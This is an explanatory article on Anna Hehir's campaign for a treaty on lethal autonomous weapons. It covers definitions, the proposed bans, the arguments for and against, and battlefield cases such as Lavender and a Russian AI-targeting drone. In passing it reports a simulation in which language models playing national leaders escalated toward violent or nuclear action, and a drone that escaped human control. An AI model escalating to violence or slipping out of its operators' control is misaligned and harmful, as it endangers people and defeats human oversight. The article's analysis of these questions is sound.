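# Anna Hehir's campaign for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons

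## Who Anna Hehir is and what treaty she wants

Anna Hehir is Head of Military AI Governance at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. She argues for an international treaty on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. The treaty would ban some of these weapons and limit how armed forces use the others. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. Supporters of a treaty also look to the UN General Assembly in New York, where every UN member has a vote and no single state can block a decision.

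### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets using sensor data, without a further human decision. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025), cameras, radar or heat sensors feed data to software, the software identifies a target, and the weapon fires without an operator's approval. The person who launched it chose, at most, a kind of target and a place to look. FLI's introductory handbook, *A Diplomat’s Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), calls the stored description of what to attack a "target profile". It might be the radar signature of a missile, or a set of faces. UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

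The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet preset criteria. A remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper falls outside the definition because a crew on the ground watches its video feed and decides on every strike.

AI targeting support, software that proposes targets to a human who formally decides, also falls outside it. The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli army program that identified up to 37,000 potential targets in Gaza, according to Swissinfo's *‘We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons’* (2024). Intelligence sources told reporters that the army allowed for a 10% error margin. Lavender can contribute to a great many deaths, but it is not an autonomous weapon because it does not launch anything.

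These distinctions are less clear in practice. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told Swissinfo in 2024 that armed forces still remotely piloted or oversaw some drones that sellers advertised as autonomous. The same drone can therefore be autonomous on one flight and remotely piloted on the next. Targeting support is similarly hard to classify, because an officer who has a few seconds to approve a computer's suggestion is still formally the one who decides.

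In an April 2024 podcast interview, Axios' *Anna Hehir*, Hehir defined lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that can "select, target, and engage without human intervention". Her examples ranged from a home-made sentry gun, or even a paintball gun, with basic face recognition to drones, "loyal wingman" aircraft that fly beside crewed planes, and a submarine. Her definition evidently depends on whether the weapon picks its own target and fires, regardless of its size, price or sophistication, so it excludes a stealth bomber whose crew chooses the targets.

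She also defined autonomous weapons more simply, as weapons that decide to kill with no human taking part. The ICRC's definition is broader and covers any system that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. That includes a gun that shoots down missiles on its own, even if it kills no one. The simpler definition is good enough for a podcast audience, but a treaty needs the broader one because many of the weapons it would regulate attack objects.

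### Her career, and FLI before she came

Hehir worked in diplomacy before she began campaigning on autonomous weapons. According to the biography on the Future of Life Institute's *Anna Hehir* page, she spent six years with Australia's foreign ministry, as a policy officer at the embassy in Paris, and worked at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in Geneva. She managed advocacy campaigns for the Fair Internship Initiative, which presses for better treatment of interns in the UN system, and for the Oaktree Foundation, an Australian youth charity. She has a bachelor's degree in French and Modern Standard Arabic from the University of Melbourne and a master's in human rights and humanitarian action from Sciences Po in Paris.

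She seems to have joined the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in late 2022, since its *Archives* date her profile page to 14 November of that year. On 16 February 2023, she and her FLI colleague Mark Brakel hosted a panel with the AI researcher Stuart Russell at REAIM, a summit on military AI in The Hague, according to FLI's *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023).

Hehir's early title was program manager for autonomous weapons systems. By September 2026, she had the broader title of Head of Military AI Governance, according to *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI has similarly broadened its handbook, now published as *A Diplomat’s Guide to Military AI* (2024) and last updated in November 2026. FLI credits the handbook to its policy team, and there is no public record of Hehir's individual contribution.

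FLI dates from 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. Many people know it for the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Its work on weapons began earlier, seven years before Hehir joined.

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers announced the open letter with the quadcopter example at their field's main international conference. They wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". FLI hosted the letter and verified the signatures. About 1,500 researchers and technologists signed initially, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, according to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The count on FLI's site has since passed 34,000.

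The letter had appealed for a ban, which only governments could deliver. Three years later, the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) committed its signatories not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Common Dreams (2018) counted more than 160 companies and groups and 2,400 individuals at the launch, and the pledge now has 5,218 signatures. Nothing enforces it, and its text presents it as a stopgap until there is international law on these weapons.

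A letter from health professionals followed in 2019 but drew far fewer signatures, 276. FLI also made the *Slaughterbots* films and began to work directly with diplomats. In a summary of its activities for the UN, the Future of Life Institute (2022) reported that it had hosted a consultation on AI and peace in September 2020 and had addressed an intergovernmental conference on human control at the Austrian foreign minister's invitation. When Hehir took over the campaign, it already had public support among scientists and some access to governments.

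### The treaty, clause by clause

Hehir wants what diplomats call a legally binding instrument, which is a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it, unlike a declaration or a set of guidelines. She told Axios that it should contain both prohibitions and regulations. The Future of Life Institute makes the same demand in slightly more detail on its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* page.

One prohibition would cover weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Most treaty supporters propose "meaningful human control" as the standard, which requires that a person understands the weapon, can predict its effects and can limit or stop its use. The phrase was vague for years. Jones (2020), in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, admitted that people were still debating the word "meaningful", and that "sufficient control" and "human in the loop" were rival terms.

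Diplomats have since given the idea more content. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch went through the relevant paragraph of the CCW's draft text in September 2026, in a statement to the convention's drafting body, the Group of Governmental Experts. The paragraph has four main requirements:

- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a human can assess whether its use is lawful and ethical.
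- Commanders restrict the types of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of engagements.
- Only a human can change the target or the mission.
- Someone can deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

An inspector or a military lawyer could check most of these, which nobody could do with the bare word "meaningful".

FLI lists highly unpredictable weapons separately, but they fail the same standard because an operator who cannot foresee what a weapon will do does not control it in any useful sense. Hinds gave the example of machines that learn on their own, which may no longer behave as they did when their makers tested them.

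The other prohibition would cover weapons that target people. "Algorithms should not target humans," Hehir told Axios. The ban would apply no matter how well the weapon worked, and it would protect combatants as well as civilians. The law of war lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers, and an accurate machine might one day tell them from civilians, but Hehir's treaty would still forbid the machine to select enemy soldiers as targets.

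The treaty would regulate the autonomous weapons it does not ban. Hehir accepts that future weapons will have some autonomy, and she does not ask states to give it up. The Future of Life Institute handbook suggests limits on where and for how long such weapons operate. Human Rights Watch says the purpose of these rules is to ensure that every autonomous weapon outside the bans operates only under meaningful human control.

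Jones wrote in 2020 that the best outcome was an outright ban on autonomous weapons, defined as weapons that work without meaningful human control. Jones left out missile defence because its targets are not human. That definition already contained much of what FLI now puts into the treaty's clauses, so the treaty is less of a retreat from FLI's earlier position than it looks. The main changes are that states would have to accept rules for the weapons they keep, and that an autonomous weapon aimed at people would be illegal even under close supervision.

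### The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots

Hehir's scheme is very close to the ICRC's, and FLI's own page refers readers to the Red Cross position. The ICRC's position matters because it is the traditional guardian of the law of war and does not campaign as FLI does. In a March 2026 paper, the ICRC (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose workings and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and on those that armed forces design or use to target humans directly. It would restrict all others by type of target and by the duration, scale and area of their operation. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, repeated the call for both bans in August 2026, as JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported.

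The one difference in wording that could matter is that the ICRC's first ban covers weapons people can't predict, while Hehir's covers weapons people can't control. A drone might do exactly what its makers say it will, yet be impossible to call back after launch. Because it is predictable, the ICRC would probably restrict it rather than ban it, but Hehir's ban could cover it.

Without the phrase "or use" in the ICRC's second ban, a manufacturer could sell a weapon for use against vehicles, and the buyer could then load a target profile of human shapes.

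Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations in 70 countries, which Human Rights Watch helped to found. It too wants prohibitions and regulations. The treaty elements that Human Rights Watch has proposed add a general obligation for states to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". This obligation covers what armed forces do, whatever equipment they use, so it would apply even to weapons that no clause foresaw. A treaty with only Hehir's three clauses would depend more on its definition of an autonomous weapon, and states would probably fight over that definition.

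Human Rights Watch also wants the treaty to refer to human rights law, which applies to police forces as well as armies. Hehir is also worried about uses outside the military, and told Axios that without agreed norms these weapons would spread to policing and border control.

All three organisations want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The CCW draft did not include one at the start of September 2026. Docherty asked for it in the statement to the expert group, but said the change could wait for negotiations and urged states to adopt the text as it stood or in a stronger form. Later that month Hehir likewise pointed to the draft that states had agreed and called treaty negotiations "the clear next step". This approach is a risk for supporters of a treaty, because they would start with a text that military powers had already accepted but would have to win one of their two bans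 afterwards.

### How the scheme would sort real weapons

Many warships carry a gun, such as the American Phalanx, to shoot down incoming missiles. In automatic mode it finds and tracks a missile by radar and opens fire, because a sailor would be too slow. By the ICRC's definition this is an autonomous weapon, but neither ban would cover it. It targets objects rather than people and covers only a small area around the ship, and the crew know what it shoots at and can switch it off.

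The regulations would therefore cover the gun. They might allow it to fire only at incoming munitions and only while the ship is under threat, and require a sailor to supervise it. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* suggests that states could reasonably go further and exempt systems that protect human life by firing only at incoming munitions. The navy would keep its gun in either case, which is one reason why it is easier to persuade governments to accept a two-part treaty than a ban on all autonomy.

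Suppose an operator releases a small drone with a camera, an explosive charge and a folder of photographs over a town. The drone compares faces with the photographs and dives at the first match. Hehir's treaty would ban it because it selects a person and attacks. The ban would apply even if the face recognition never failed, if everyone in the folder were an enemy officer, or if the operator could recall the drone at any moment.

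If the drone instead sends each match back to the operator and waits for approval, it no longer meets the definition. It is then a remotely operated weapon with AI targeting support, which the existing law of war covers but the new treaty would not. Approval keeps a human in control only if the operator really decides whether to approve each match. Hehir mentioned in the same interview that military operators tend to trust automated systems blindly, a habit known as automation bias. An operator who approved every match within two seconds would defeat most of the treaty's purpose without breaking it.

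A loitering munition that hunts tanks is harder to classify than either. It is a drone that circles an area, then dives onto a target and explodes. A tank is an object, so the ban on targeting people directly does not apply, although the crew may well die. Whether anyone controls the weapon depends on the mission. If it searches a short stretch of front for ten minutes, the operator can know what is there and foresee what it will hit. If it searches a whole province for a day, civilians will move in and out, and the operator's knowledge will be out of date long before the attack. The same munition would be regulated on the first mission and banned on the second, and negotiators would have to decide how long and how wide a search to allow.

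## Her arguments for a binding treaty and the objections to them

Hehir gave her reasons at greatest length in the April 2024 interview with Axios. She returned to most of them two years later in a Tech Policy Press op-ed about the war in Iran. Some of her reasons support a ban on weapons that target people, and others support a ban on weapons that nobody controls. A few are about AI targeting support, which her treaty would not cover.

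### Telling who is a lawful target

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and protects combatants once they surrender. Hehir told Axios that a person can surrender by raising their hands or waving a white flag, and that an algorithm can't make sense of that in a split second. Hehir (2026) wrote in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that algorithms "perceive patterns, not context". A soldier who surrenders still has a soldier's shape and uniform, and so matches the pattern. If she is right, a machine that selects human targets will sometimes kill people whom the law protects.

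Her other example is a child who takes part in the fighting. The law may allow a soldier to shoot that child, so a machine could do so legally, but she said a human soldier "would never do that" because of moral scruples. More accurate software would not address this point, because the machine in the example has made no legal error. Developers could program the machine never to fire at children, but it would then have to identify a child reliably during a battle.

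Hehir's "never" is too strong. The interviewer, Niala Boodhoo, pointed out that human soldiers were killing children in current wars and suggested that machines might make more ethical decisions. Hehir did not address the comparison and turned to the risk of war. Opponents of a treaty rely on this comparison. A Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters in May 2025 that autonomous weapons might pose less risk to civilians than conventional ones, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*.

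Some cases support the Pentagon's side. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the arms maker Anduril, says the choice is between smart weapons and dumb weapons, as Common Dreams reported. That leaves out smart weapons that wait for a person's decision. The Vincennes crew would have held its fire if it had accepted the system's identification, so the system did not need the power to fire on its own.

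UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality* reports that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found that AI could help armed forces distinguish targets and avoid excessive harm to civilians. The examples are tools that advise commanders or analyse surveillance data, and a state could use them all and still join Hehir's treaty.

Neither Hehir nor the Pentagon spokesperson gave error rates for machines and soldiers on the same task, so it is unclear which make fewer mistakes. Hehir also argued in the op-ed that a weapon that can tell friend from foe can hunt down particular people or groups, an objection that doesn't depend on the answer. Greater accuracy would make such a weapon more useful to an assassin, while also making it safer for bystanders.

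### A drone war in the Taiwan Strait

Hehir also argues that weapons without crews make it easier to go to war, because a government that uses them risks none of its own soldiers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) called "risk-free" intervention an illusion, since these weapons don't protect civilians in the other country.

Her main example is Taiwan. In August 2023 the United States announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones with some autonomy, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. In her scenario, both countries fill the Taiwan Strait with such drones and keep their people out of it, and then one drone opens fire. Hehir did not say what would set it off, but *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler et al., 2025) describes a plausible trigger,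 in which an autonomous border patrol mistakes warning shots for an attack and shoots back.

The other side's drones return fire, and the exchange spreads faster than any officer can follow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this kind of escalation to a market crash, except that a crash costs only money. Hehir said that when commanders catch up, they may not know what triggered the fighting or what data the machines were using. Neither of the two nuclear-armed governments can then be sure that it was an accident.

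The early steps are believable. Hehir wrote that in a recent US Navy test, a drone escaped human control for only three minutes and capsized a tugboat, whose captain had to be rescued by the Coast Guard. The step from a drone battle to nuclear war is much less certain. People still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and Hehir herself told Axios that the United States and China both regard an automated launch as a red line. Shooting down a drone also kills no crew, so there are no deaths to avenge. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said it would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

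A large drone attack might still frighten a nuclear power because, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), autonomous weapons could destroy nuclear weapons and their command systems especially quickly. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate would have less time to find out whether an attack was a mistake.

Experiments with language models add little to this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a simulation in which Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of rival nations. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. But these were general-purpose chatbots, now several generations old, and they were making foreign policy, which is quite different from steering a drone.

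The usual objection is that drones save soldiers' lives and that a country without them may fail to deter one that has them. Boodhoo asked whether the United States would lose a major military advantage by holding back while China went ahead. Hehir replied, "It's not an arms race. It's a suicide race." She thought it foolish to compete over an unpredictable technology and said the United States was staking its security on something many other states could easily acquire.

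Her reply works only if the weapons are too unreliable to be worth having, and armed forces have practical reasons to disagree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, still accepts that there is a serious case for autonomy. The strongest argument is that an autonomous drone can carry on when jamming cuts its radio link, whereas a remotely piloted one becomes useless. Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute adds in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons can make up for a shortage of soldiers and, if cheap, are easy to replace.

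Jamming also prevents anyone from calling the drone back, so the best military argument for autonomy applies in the conditions that Hehir fears most. She isn't asking any country to disarm alone, since a treaty would bind its rivals too. But "suicide race" is a weak answer to a government whose rival refuses to sign. In May 2025, according to Mofibo, she discussed on the podcast *Global Dispatches* why a treaty could make a difference even without key powers.

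### Bad data and trusting operators

Hehir told Axios that armed forces lack the data to train their targeting software properly. An enemy won't supply pictures of its own equipment and troops, and exercises are a poor imitation of war. The enemy may also spoof or poison the data that an army does collect, for example by planting false examples so that the software learns to ignore a real tank.

The war in Ukraine has since given both sides a great deal of drone footage, which weakens the point about scarcity, but that footage is of little help for a war elsewhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly in Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different. There would be no warning of this, since its wrong answers would come with the same confidence as its right ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues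 point out that even a broadly trained weapon may do worse in the tropics than its training would suggest if the army then tests and adjusts it only in temperate Europe.

A human supervisor could catch such mistakes, but Hehir doubts that supervisors will, because of automation bias. She said studies in armed forces were finding this bias, though she did not name one. In a well-known case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army researchers later found an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" among Patriot operators, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019).

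Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers are especially prone to this. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a task that civilians in nine countries had done in 2022. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and decided from the wings and tail whether the plane was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which could be wrong, from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer.

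The cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and the civilians 11.6%. The cadets switched more often when the adviser had a good record (8.5%) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), while the civilians switched about equally often in both cases. The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and that military education may help.

This is some evidence against Hehir, but it is weaker than it looks. In practice rounds without advice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. People who are good at a task have less reason to change their minds. The switching rates also combine responses to good and bad advice, and a cadet earning bonus points in a classroom is under less pressure than an officer in a war. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when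 the automation was consistently accurate. If that holds in war, operators will check the software least carefully when it is most reliable, and miss its rare mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt Hehir's example of operators in Gaza approving targets within seconds. They think the early reports of this about Lavender, the Israeli targeting program, were probably wrong. They attribute the program's use to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept.

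Automation bias arises only where a human is still involved, so it is an awkward argument for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It is an argument for a demanding standard of human control. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the law give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. The cadets had more than five seconds to look at a single aeroplane.

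### Police, borders and armed groups

To show how these weapons could spread beyond the battlefield, Hehir described to Axios a row of sentry guns along a border wall with no guards present. The guns could kill people for crossing a line, looking a certain way or wearing certain clothes. Bonnie Docherty expects the same spread, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The example helps Hehir's case because the usual military arguments for autonomy don't apply. Nobody is jamming the guns' radio link, and a guard could easily make the decision to fire.

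A ban on targeting people would cover that gun if the treaty applied outside armed conflict. Armed groups are a harder problem. In the op-ed, Hehir warned that cheap and capable autonomous weapons could reach terrorists as well as governments that murder their opponents. When Boodhoo asked about terrorists, Hehir said an attack could already have happened a year or two earlier but was not inevitable. She said terrorists could also use biological weapons but don't, because governments created safeguards.

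Non-state groups have used biological weapons, though rarely. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh poisoned salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill. The safeguards against such weapons also depend on governments being able to lock up or track dangerous materials, and an autonomous drone needs none. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the drone in a Russian strike in July 2026 ran on a small Nvidia computer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Hehir herself says that even a paintball gun with face recognition would count as an autonomous weapon. A treaty could stop arms companies in member states from mass-producing autonomous weapons, and so keep the best ones off the black market, but it could do little to stop a competent hobbyist from building one.

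### The biological and chemical weapons precedent

Hehir's most hopeful argument comes from the Cold War. She told Axios that armed forces once saw biological and chemical weapons as an exciting technology that would revolutionise warfare. The major powers then realised that the risks outweighed the benefits, partly because the weapons could harm their own troops, and made binding agreements not to use them. She thinks autonomous weapons are now in the same phase of hype, and wants governments to reach the same conclusion before a disaster forces them to. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, likewise said that disarmament can succeed in times of deep hostility.

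History supports part of this. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the Soviet Union three years later. But the Soviet Union then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who might have found the programme. It did help make these weapons shameful, so that even states that cheated had to hide them, but a state that relied on Soviet promises would have been badly wrong for nearly two decades.

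Cheating on an autonomous weapons treaty would be easier than cheating on a chemical weapons ban. Inspectors can count chemical shells and watch workers destroy them. A remotely piloted drone may need only new software to become autonomous, and its owner could install that after the inspectors left. Giving inspectors access to the software wouldn't fully solve the problem. No method exists for verifying whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

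The analogy's larger weakness is that the United States gave up little in 1969. Biological weapons were slow and hard to aim, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are useful in ordinary fighting. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the West Point study, said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 armed forces had deployed them since the early 1980s. Those forces have kept the weapons despite having had plenty of time to decide that they backfire.

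But most of that experience is with simpler machines. Older air defences such as Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules, and engineers can trace afterwards why they fired, as Americans for Responsible Innovation explains. A machine-learning system picks up its rules from examples, and it can fail unpredictably in new surroundings. Forty years of experience with ship guns therefore tells us little about how a drone that has learned to recognise people will perform. Hehir's prediction could still come true for such drones, but only if they fail often enough to deter generals from using them.

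### Whether existing law is enough

The United States objects that the law of war already covers every weapon. The Pentagon spokesperson who talked to Reuters in 2025 had yet to hear a convincing case for new law. KSL reported that Amnesty International counts Russia, China and India among the other countries that prefer existing law or national guidelines. In a 2019 set of guiding principles, states agreed that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

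Hehir answered this objection with a calculation. The law asks commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain separately for each strike. One strike that kills ten civilians may be lawful. If AI helps an army carry out 1,000 such strikes in a day, 10,000 civilians could die without a single violation. Her numbers are hypothetical, but the United States and Israel claimed a similar pace in their 2026 campaign in Iran. They said they hit 4,000 targets in the first four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against ISIS.

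A defender of existing law could reply that the military gains also add up. If every strike is proportionate, the army has destroyed 1,000 worthwhile targets, and a larger war kills more people whatever technology the two sides use. Hehir's treaty would not solve the problem. It might limit how many attacks one autonomous weapon can make, but in her example a human could approve each of the 1,000 strikes, which would make the software AI targeting support rather than an autonomous weapon. The same objection applies to much of the op-ed. Hehir mentions the bombing of a school in Minab that killed nearly 200 children and teachers, but acknowledges that the main public explanation is human error.

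She makes a better argument in the same article. When pressed about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Existing law assumes that someone can reconstruct how an attack happened and who was responsible. If the armed force doesn't know whether AI was involved, investigators have little to work with, and a rule on record-keeping would do more good than another general principle.

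Her example of the child who takes part in fighting also bears on this question. Existing law sets out whom a soldier may kill but does not require a human to make the choice. Anyone who thinks a human should have to make it therefore needs a new rule, however well armies obey the existing ones.

### Blanchard's objection to "ban or bust"

Blanchard takes the dangers seriously but thinks the argument over a treaty has become too narrow. States publicly debate whether to negotiate a binding treaty, but Blanchard's research with a SIPRI colleague found that policymakers are considering many more options, including political declarations, guidance on how existing law applies, and continued talks. Some officials see these as steps towards binding law. According to Yang in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*, Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, also favours pragmatic dialogue and thinks a major convention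 is unlikely in the short term.

Hehir's treaty would allow many autonomous weapons under rules, so "ban or bust" is not quite a fair description of her position. She also sees a use for quiet diplomacy. She told Axios that armed forces don't want unpredictable weapons either, and that rivals can privately agree not to use systems that both have tested and found inadequate. Her real disagreement with Blanchard is about whether smaller steps lead to a treaty or replace it. Blanchard reports that some policymakers share her worry that a modest agreement could use up the political will for a stronger one. Blanchard also doesn't promise that a more open debate would produce a deal, since it might reveal that states agree on more than they realise or that they have even more to disagree about.

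A non-binding text may work nearly as well as a treaty for some of the problems. By October 2024, almost 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges them to train personnel to resist automation bias, and the CCW's draft of May 2025 included much the same recommendation, as Kahn and colleagues note. Armies have their own reasons to want operators who notice mistakes, but far less reason to give up a weapon that works while their rivals keep it. A declaration gives them very little assurance that their rivals will give it up too. A treaty offers more, but without a way to check the software, armies would still have to take much of their rivals' compliance on trust.

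## Battlefield evidence, the weapons database and the Slaughterbots films

Hehir's arguments are more urgent if autonomous weapons are already killing people. She told Axios in April 2024 that such weapons were in use, citing Libya, Ukraine and Gaza. None of the three is a confirmed case of a machine picking its own target and killing someone. A better documented case came in July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Ukraine.

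### Libya and Ukraine

Hehir said the official first use of an autonomous weapon "is believed to be in Libya in 2020". She named the Kargu, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The claim comes from a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. The panel wrote that forces allied with the Tripoli government, which Turkey supported, chased the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar, and that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted these troops down. It said the weapons needed no data link to an operator.

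The panel established that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya in breach of the embargo. It did not identify a strike in which a Kargu chose its own target, or anyone killed by a Kargu, and it did not explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious reason to say so after the bad publicity, and it had earlier advertised the drone's autonomy to buyers. A Kargu leaves the same wreckage whether it is operated manually or autonomously. Libya is therefore a possible first use, but "official" is too strong a word.

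Hehir was more careful about Ukraine, where she said both sides used "autonomous targeting capabilities". Her example was the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition made by a company in the Kalashnikov group. She said such weapons send out no signal, so an enemy cannot jam them by radio. That was a poor description of the Lancet at the time. Russian videos of its strikes often included footage from its own camera, so it must have been transmitting. Usually a second drone found the target and an operator steered the Lancet towards it.

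Some Lancets could apparently lock on to a target chosen by an operator, and software then kept the drone pointed at it for the last part of the flight. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, this was the only way either army had used machine vision on a large scale before the summer of 2026. Simmons-Edler and colleagues credit the THeMIS, an Estonian ground vehicle that has served in Ukraine, with autonomous navigation but only "potentially" with autonomous targeting. Hehir was right that targeting in Ukraine was becoming more automated, but a Lancet that follows an operator's choice is not an autonomous weapon by her definition.

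### Gaza and Lavender

Hehir thought it "highly probable" that autonomous weapons were in use in Gaza, because Israeli companies had developed them for what they called urban use, which she took to mean Gaza. One candidate is the Lanius, a small drone that the Israeli company Elbit designed to fly through buildings. The Future of Life Institute put it on the cover of its handbook. Hehir added that autonomy was hard to see without journalists and aid organisations on the ground.

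This is evidence that Israel could have used such weapons. Showing that it did would require a recovered weapon, a witness from the unit or a military document, and Hehir mentioned none of these. Her estimate may still be correct, but it was a guess based on the weapons on the market.

The evidence for AI targeting support in Gaza is much stronger. In the same month as the Axios interview, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts from intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender. The software used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, according to the extracts in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026). The army approved Lavender two weeks into the war. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed person came home, so that the army could bomb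 the house.

Stop Killer Robots' *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* lists some of the features behind Lavender's score, such as a person's communication patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. Many civilians also change address during a war. The Israeli army disputed the account and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack.

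Stop Killer Robots accepts that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon but objects to it because officers reportedly adopted its lists without having to examine the underlying intelligence. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the distinction between systems like Lavender and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice". Khlaaf cites an Associated Press investigation, which reported that a language model misread an Arabic word for a payment as "payload" and put people on a target list. A human caught that mistake, which is some evidence that the distinction can matter.

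Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to regulate targeting support, but it does not make Lavender evidence for Hehir's claim about Gaza.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, south-eastern Ukraine, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The drone hit a wall before it reached its target and sprayed the area with shrapnel, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reported that these were the first civilian deaths Ukraine had documented from a Russian drone with autonomous AI targeting.

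Ukrainian investigators examined this drone and other Molniyas that had hit the city. Meduza reports that they found video cameras but no antennas that an operator could have used to steer the drones. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars.

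The module from the fatal drone was not encrypted and held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera images to stay on course. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the object-recognition code was also still readable. According to the Ukrainian experts, the code showed which kinds of target the software had learned to recognise and attack.

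The investigators concluded from these finds that an operator had probably programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. As it approached, the software probably searched for something it had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks, and aimed at that.

The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but it doesn't prove that the drone chose a target. A cruise missile can also navigate by pictures of the terrain and hit a point that someone selected before launch. The Molniya differs from such a missile in its recognition code, which only Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them have described. They showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones with Nvidia modules, but the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in The New York Times article. Because that drone hit a wall, it is unclear whether its software had selected a target.

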